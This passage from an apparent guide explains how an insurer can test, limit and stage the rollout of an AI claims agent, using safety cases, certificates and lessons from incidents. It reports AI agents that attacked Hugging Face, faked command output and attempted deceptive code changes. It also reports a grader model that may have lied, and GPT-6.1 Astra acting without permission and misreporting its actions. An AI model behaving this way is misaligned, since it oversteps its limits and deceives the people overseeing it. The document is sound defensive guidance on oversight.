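OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigators could study what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. They did not assess whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents might have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation should cover such causes and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

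The investigators also couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had records of just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and could not rule out tampering with some of them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose output the agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would be harder to find.

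The investigators used AI agents to help read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and this added to the usual problems with model graders. Sol often accepted the attackers' own view of their behaviour. In one case it summarised a deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was malicious. Sol's agents also missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and METR could not rule out that some of them had lied.

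As a result, some of METR's findings are stronger than others. The message board and the attack are well established, because people could read messages and compare them with the actions of the agents that sent them, and Hugging Face had seen the break-in for itself. Estimates such as the roughly 60% of messages that were about the attack depend more on Sol's classifications. The finding that agents hid little of their activity is weaker still, because agents that hid it successfully would have left less evidence.

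### What incident databases and reporting duties add

An incident database collects cases from many companies. It can prove that a kind of harm happens and help others recognise it, but it can't show whether a system is becoming safer without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared driverless-car cases in the AI Incident Database with 23.4 million miles driven in California. Incidents rose very slightly over time and incidents per mile fell, but both trends were small enough to be due to chance.

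The study's average was 1.67 incidents per million miles. This is not very comparable to the 2.1 crashes per million miles that US police record for human drivers, because the database includes near misses and software faults that no driver would report to the police. The average also counts incidents from several places but only the miles driven in California.

A legal duty to report can make the numbers more complete. Since 2021 the US road safety agency has required operators of driverless cars to report crashes, and it can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent, so a company can't simply leave out an embarrassing crash. The duty doesn't make mileage public, however. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses every operator's reports without mileage data, so it can compare the mix of crash types but not how often crashes happen.

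Complete reporting can also make a safe system look dangerous. Infobae notes that Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months. Under the federal order, these include minor contacts. In about 41% of the Waymo collisions for which the company made an estimate, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers would often drive away from such light contact without telling anyone.

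The insurer could face the same problem if it improved its monitoring. Suppose its assistant leaks 20 times in three months and staff notice 10% of the leaks, so they record two. They then install a monitor that catches 60%, and fix a fault that caused half the leaks. In the next three months the assistant leaks ten times and staff record six. Recorded leaks have tripled, although real leaks have halved. The managers need to know how much their detection has improved to interpret the increase.

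Publicity can discourage a company from looking for incidents or letting outsiders investigate them. METR acknowledges that its worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about how to write and redact its report, though it stands by its conclusions. Buyers can create the same pressure if they avoid every developer with a long list of incidents, and they may end up choosing one that hasn't looked for any.

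## How a firm can establish safety without the system's own recommendation

Buyers can collect evidence in their own business instead of choosing a system by the number of incidents its developer has reported. Suppose the home insurer wants an AI agent to settle claims of up to $1,000. The agent would read the customer's account, photos, invoices and policy, then decide what to pay. Clerks now settle the 10,000 such claims the insurer receives each week. Both the agent and the vendor that sells it recommend it for the job. These figures are invented, but the method works with others.

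### Setting the limits first

Managers should write down the outcomes they can't accept, and a limit for each, before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose limits the agent has already met.

| Outcome | Limit | At 10,000 claims a week |
|---|---|---|
| Serious settlement error: refusing a valid claim, or paying at least $200 too much or too little | 1 in 1,000 claims | 10 a week |
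| Showing one customer's personal data to another | 1 in 100,000 claims | One every ten weeks |
| Fraud that exploits a weakness in the agent | $20,000 before somebody stops it | |

The first limit matches the rate of serious errors that reviews found in the clerks' past work, about 1 in 1,000 claims. Without that baseline, managers might reject an agent that is better than their staff or accept one that is worse.

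Because the insurer saves money when the agent wrongly refuses a claim, someone who deals with customers' complaints should help to set the limits.

### Questions for the vendor

The insurer should ask the vendor for evidence about the version it would buy, doing the job it would do:

- Which model, instructions, tools and filters did the vendor test?
- How many insurance claims did the tests include, and how many serious errors did the agent make?
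- Who ran the tests, and could they publish a bad result?
- How many attempts did red-teamers get, and how often did they succeed?
- Which faults does the vendor already know about?
- Can the insurer stay on this version, and how much notice will it get of a change?

A firm can reasonably ask a vendor about known faults. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations even when announcing incremental updates to ChatGPT. A vendor may have good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, but much less reason to hide how many claims its agent got wrong.

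The vendor has often tested the agent only on general office documents. Those results can help the insurer decide whether the agent is worth testing, but they can't show how it reads the insurer's own policies.

### A test made from the insurer's own claims

The insurer has thousands of closed claims that no vendor has seen. Staff should cut each file back to what it contained on the day of the decision, because an agent that finds the payment letter can copy the answer.

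The test needs two separate parts. Staff draw the first at random from recent claims to estimate how often the agent makes errors. For the second, they pick difficult cases, such as a flood that damaged two homes or a claim by a customer who has since died. This part is better for finding faults, but staff can't use it to estimate the error rate because the cases aren't typical.

If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, testing it may reveal the claims used as test cases to the vendor. The contract should forbid the vendor from keeping these claims or training on them, and the insurer should still replace them regularly.

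People then grade the agent's decisions. Two experienced clerks should decide each claim without seeing what the agent or the original clerk did, and a third should settle any disagreement. The original settlement can't serve as the answer key, because clerks make mistakes too. Graders who read the agent's fluent explanation first may be persuaded by it.

Once the agent is deployed, people should grade a new random sample every week. They should also examine every severe case, including all refusals, complaints and claims involving an injury. The insurer should exclude these cases from its estimate of the error rate, for the same reason it excludes the difficult test cases.

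### What 600 clean claims allow

Suppose people grade 600 randomly chosen claims and find no serious error. By the rule of three, the agent's rate of serious errors is probably below 0.5%. At 10,000 claims a week, that rate would still mean 50 serious errors, five times the insurer's limit. The agent's error rate may be far lower, but the insurer doesn't yet have the evidence to know.

Clerks should therefore keep checking every decision before it is approved. If the agent made 50 serious errors a week and the clerks caught 80% of them, ten would get through, which is the limit. The insurer can measure what share of errors clerks catch by adding wrong decisions to their queue. It should repeat this test every few months, since a clerk who has approved hundreds of good decisions in a row may stop reading closely.

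The insurer would need 3,000 graded claims with no serious error to show, without the clerks' help, that the agent meets the limit. At 15 minutes per claim, grading 600 claims once takes 150 hours, and grading 3,000 takes 750. Getting a second opinion roughly doubles the time. This is a lot of work, but much less than settling 10,000 claims every week.

### Limits that the agent cannot change

Permissions reduce harm even when nobody knows the error rate. The insurer might set these:

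- The agent can open only the file of the claim it is working on.
- It can pay only into a bank account that the insurer verified before the claim.
- It needs a clerk's approval to pay more than $5,000 a month into any one account.
- It can't refuse a claim or pay less than the customer asked for. It passes those cases to a clerk.
- It can make only a fixed number of payments an hour.

The rule about refusals deals with a harm that customers often don't notice or report. The hourly cap matters because software can repeat a mistake quickly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code in 2012. The code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

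The insurer's payment and file systems should enforce these limits, because an agent may not follow a written instruction. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

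An outside red team should then attack a copy of the agent that has the same permissions but fictional customers. The team's budget should reflect what a criminal could gain. A fraud ring with a reliable trick might take $200,000 by submitting 200 false claims of $1,000 each, so an afternoon of testing would be poor evidence that the agent can resist such a ring. The team should also try to get around the agent's permission limits, for example by spreading payments over many accounts.

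### Release in stages

The insurer can give the agent more freedom as the evidence accumulates:

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Proposes decisions that nobody acts on | 600 graded claims with no serious error |
| Approval | Proposes decisions that a clerk must approve | 3,000 graded claims in total with no serious error |
| Limited release | Pays 500 claims a week by itself, each under $500 | Six months within every limit |
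| Wider release | Pays most claims up to $1,000 by itself | None, but weekly grading continues |

If staff grade 300 random claims a week during the approval stage, it will last at least eight weeks.

The condition for leaving that stage is strict. An agent with a true rate of one serious error in 5,000 claims, five times better than the limit, has only a 55% chance of handling 3,000 claims without one. The insurer could instead allow at most one serious error over 4,750 claims, which would give the same agent a 75% chance of passing. Under either rule, an agent whose rate is exactly at the limit would wrongly pass about 5% of the time.

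The insurer has to choose one of the two rules in advance. If it starts with the first rule and switches to the second after seeing an error, the chance of wrongly passing that agent rises to nearly 8%. Each further extension would raise that chance again, even if it seemed reasonable at the time.

Before launch, managers also need to set rules for stopping the agent. During the limited release, people could check all 500 weekly payments and pause the agent if they find three serious errors in a week. An agent whose rate of serious errors is exactly at the limit would trigger a pause about once in 70 weeks, while one with ten times that rate would have an 88% chance of triggering it in the first week. A single data leak should also stop the agent, because the file permissions were supposed to prevent all leaks.

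An experienced clerk who finds the agent's decisions odd should be able to delay the next stage while somebody investigates, even if no measurement shows a problem. OpenAI overrode similar misgivings when it launched a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and a slower release would have exposed fewer people to it. The company later planned to add an "alpha" phase to some launches, in which volunteers try a model first.

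David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, argues that releasing AI systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear is no longer sufficient for increasingly powerful AI, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wants leading developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. His objection to staged release has less force for a wrong payment of $300, which the insurer can correct with an apology and another payment. It applies fully to a leak of a neighbour's medical details, because the insurer can't undo the disclosure. The insurer should learn about settlement errors through staged release, but it should have strong protection against leaks from the first day.

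A stopping rule also needs people who can take over the work. If the insurer dismisses its clerks after the wider release, a pause will leave 10,000 customers a week waiting for money, and managers will find reasons to keep the agent running.

### Logs, changes and a signature

If something goes wrong, the insurer will need to know which files the agent opened, what it paid, which version was running and who approved the decision. The payment and file systems should record this and send it to storage the agent can't alter. An agent's own account isn't enough. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done, and agents in the Hugging Face incident faked the output of some commands. OpenAI now recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The logs will contain customers' details,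 so the insurer should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

Any change to the agent's configuration can make earlier results out of date. After a small change, such as a new sentence in the instructions, staff can rerun the difficult cases in an afternoon. After a change of model, the agent should return to the approval stage and requalify to act without approval. If the vendor changes models every two months, the agent may never leave that stage, and the insurer should know this before it calculates the savings.

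One named person should sign the decision to start each stage and have the power to stop the agent without asking anyone. The head of claims might be suitable, unless her bonus depends on how much the agent saves. Whoever is chosen needs a deputy for nights and weekends. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI proposes automatically pausing a training run if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. The insurer could apply the same rule to its payments.

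### Separation of duties

Companies usually prevent an employee who requests a payment from also approving it. The same principle, called separation of duties, should apply to the agent:

- It doesn't choose its own tests, because it might leave out the claims it handles badly.
- It doesn't grade them, because it may repeat its mistake when it checks its answer.
- It doesn't write the only summary for the person who signs. She should also get a page from the people who graded the claims, with the worst cases attached.
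- It doesn't approve its own permissions, or have the access to change them.

The same principle applies to people with a stake in the deployment, so neither the vendor nor a project manager who has promised savings by a set date should decide which errors count as serious.

The agent's suggestions are still useful as hypotheses. If staff ask where it might go wrong and it says it struggles with handwritten invoices, they can test it on 100 from old claims. If it performs well, they have lost a day. They should still check for problems it didn't mention, so the clerks should write their own list before they read the agent's.

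A second AI model can catch some of the agent's errors, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a convincing fake invoice may get past both. Suppose the agent makes 50 serious errors a week and the second model catches 60% of them. The remaining 20 are still twice the limit. The second model might also wrongly flag 2% of the sound decisions, giving clerks about 200 more claims to examine. Simple fixed rules are a good addition because they fail in different ways. For example, a persuasive letter can't affect a program that only compares the name on the bank account with the name on the policy.

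### Joining the evidence in a safety case

By now the insurer has test results, permissions, red-team findings and reports on its clerks. A safety case combines them into one structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The person who signs also needs to see the known gaps.

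For the approval stage, the insurer's case might look like this:

| Part | Settlement errors | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims end in a serious error | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 claims expose another customer's data |
| Argument | The agent errs in at most 0.5% of claims, and clerks catch at least 80% of its errors | The agent can't open any other customer's file |
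| Evidence | 600 graded claims without a serious error; clerks caught 88 of 100 planted errors | Engineers and a red team tried to open other files and failed |
| Known gaps | Few flood claims in the sample; planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | A customer's own file may contain a neighbour's details |

Each argument has a weakness. The argument about settlement errors multiplies two bounds, each with 95% confidence. Either could be wrong, so the insurer can count on only about 90% confidence in the result. The argument about leaks depends mostly on the file permissions, because the 600 claims are far too few to test a limit of 1 in 100,000. The gap in the last row is serious enough that the insurer should remove neighbours' medical details from the files before the agent reads them.

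Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for starting with a finished model, when a developer looks for dangerous behaviour and fails to find it. They argue that a safety case should begin with the system's design and continue until the system goes out of use.

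The insurer can't redesign the model, but it can start the safety case before it signs the contract, when a gap in the case can still change the purchase. If staff write the case a week before launch, they are more likely to defend a decision that managers have already made.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Developers have begun to adopt the same form. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

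The proposal has three parts. The technical safeguards include checking training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise tests, and setting thresholds that block a run. Developers would also use versions of the model saved during training to attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments where models train. The operational guidelines include written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. Several senior leaders would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. According to IT之家, research leaders would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. The third part covers how to investigate incidents.

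These ideas, especially the dissents and vetoes, would also help the insurer. But the proposal covers reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express notes. Even a perfect safety case for a training run would therefore not show whether the agent can read a plumber's invoice.

Mowshowitz thought the full proposal would be far better than current practice, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about its reliance on lists of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to do harm as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, and to extend the veto to the board and technical staff. The leaders he listed as having a veto all work for the company that wants to finish the run.

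In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. The insurer uses the same staged approach on a much smaller scale.

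### How a safety case can go wrong

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although about 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled.

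The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to the inquiry's findings, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it failed largely because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, but nobody treated the leaks as a warning. The people preparing the case collected old documents to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for ways it could catch fire. Neither the ministry nor QinetiQ, an independent adviser, asked enough intelligent questions. The ministry had "outsourced its thinking", according to the review's verdict in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

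The insurer could easily do the same by paying the vendor to write the safety case, leaving out the clerks, citing the agent's thousands of satisfied customers and having the head of claims sign after a slide show.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes, among MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's main criticisms of safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

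Defenders of safety cases reply that one notorious failure is weak evidence against the method. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects that Leveson gave far more space to the Nimrod than to researchers who had found benefits, and did not show that safety cases don't work. Wilkinson concedes that there is little evidence on either side, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a document prevented one. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

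With so little evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents, the insurer shouldn't treat a finished one as a further reason to trust the agent. Its value lies in the faults people find while writing and attacking it. Haddon-Cave wanted the people who operate and maintain equipment to have a major role in safety cases, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind people that the aim is to manage risk. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them. The change of emphasis is still useful, because "we have controlled these risks, and these remain" is easier to check than "the agent is safe".

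The insurer should also ask people outside the project to write the strongest case against the agent, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. Those reviewers tested its premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and found counterexamples such as Knight Capital, where one faulty change caused severe harm. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. For a claims agent, two sceptical employees might find the worst gaps in a week.

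### What certificates attest

Vendors often offer a certificate in place of some of this evidence. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and the correction of problems. A certified company has satisfied an outside auditor that its management system meets the standard, within the scope stated on the certificate.

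The auditor doesn't certify that a particular agent settles claims correctly, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. A company could follow a sound process and still sell an agent that is wrong for the job. The certification may also not cover the product the insurer wants. If 60% of vendors with adequate agents hold a certificate and 45% of other vendors do, a buyer who was 80% confident that a vendor's agent was adequate should be 84% confident after seeing the vendor's certificate.

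The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides even less assurance about a vendor. It is voluntary guidance organised around four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST doesn't certify companies against it. A vendor's claim to be "aligned with NIST" is a self-assessment unless someone else has checked it. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001, which is not a claim to hold a certificate.

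A certified vendor should be able to give the insurer its risk assessment for the agent and name the person who handles incidents. The insurer can also use the NIST framework as a free checklist for its own work.

### What a small firm can keep

A small insurer with 40 claims a week can't commission a red team or spend 750 hours grading claims. It also has less need to, because a given error rate does less damage when there are fewer claims. If an agent made serious errors on 0.5% of claims, this insurer would see about one every five weeks, while an insurer with 10,000 claims a week would see 50 a week.

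The cheapest steps are also among the most useful:

1. Write one page that names the unacceptable outcomes, the known gaps and the person who can stop the agent.
2. Limit what the agent can open and pay, using the controls in the bank's and the claims software.
3. Have a person approve every decision. At 40 claims a week and ten minutes each, this takes less than seven hours.
4. Keep records that the agent can't edit.
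5. Run 50 old claims through the agent before starting and after every change the vendor announces.

If the agent makes no serious error on 50 claims, the firm can rule out only an error rate above about 6%. This test will catch common faults but miss rare ones, so the owner should not use it as a reason to stop approving decisions. After 15 weeks of approvals, the firm will have checked 600 real claims. If the person approving them decided each claim before looking at the agent's answer, and found no serious errors, the firm could put the same 0.5% upper limit on the error rate as the larger insurer did with its test.

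Small firms can also share costs. A trade association could pay for one red-team exercise on an agent that many of its members use, and ask the vendor for evidence on their behalf. Each firm would still have to test its own policies and permissions. A firm that can't spare seven hours a week to approve decisions could let the agent sort documents and draft letters, and leave payments to a person.
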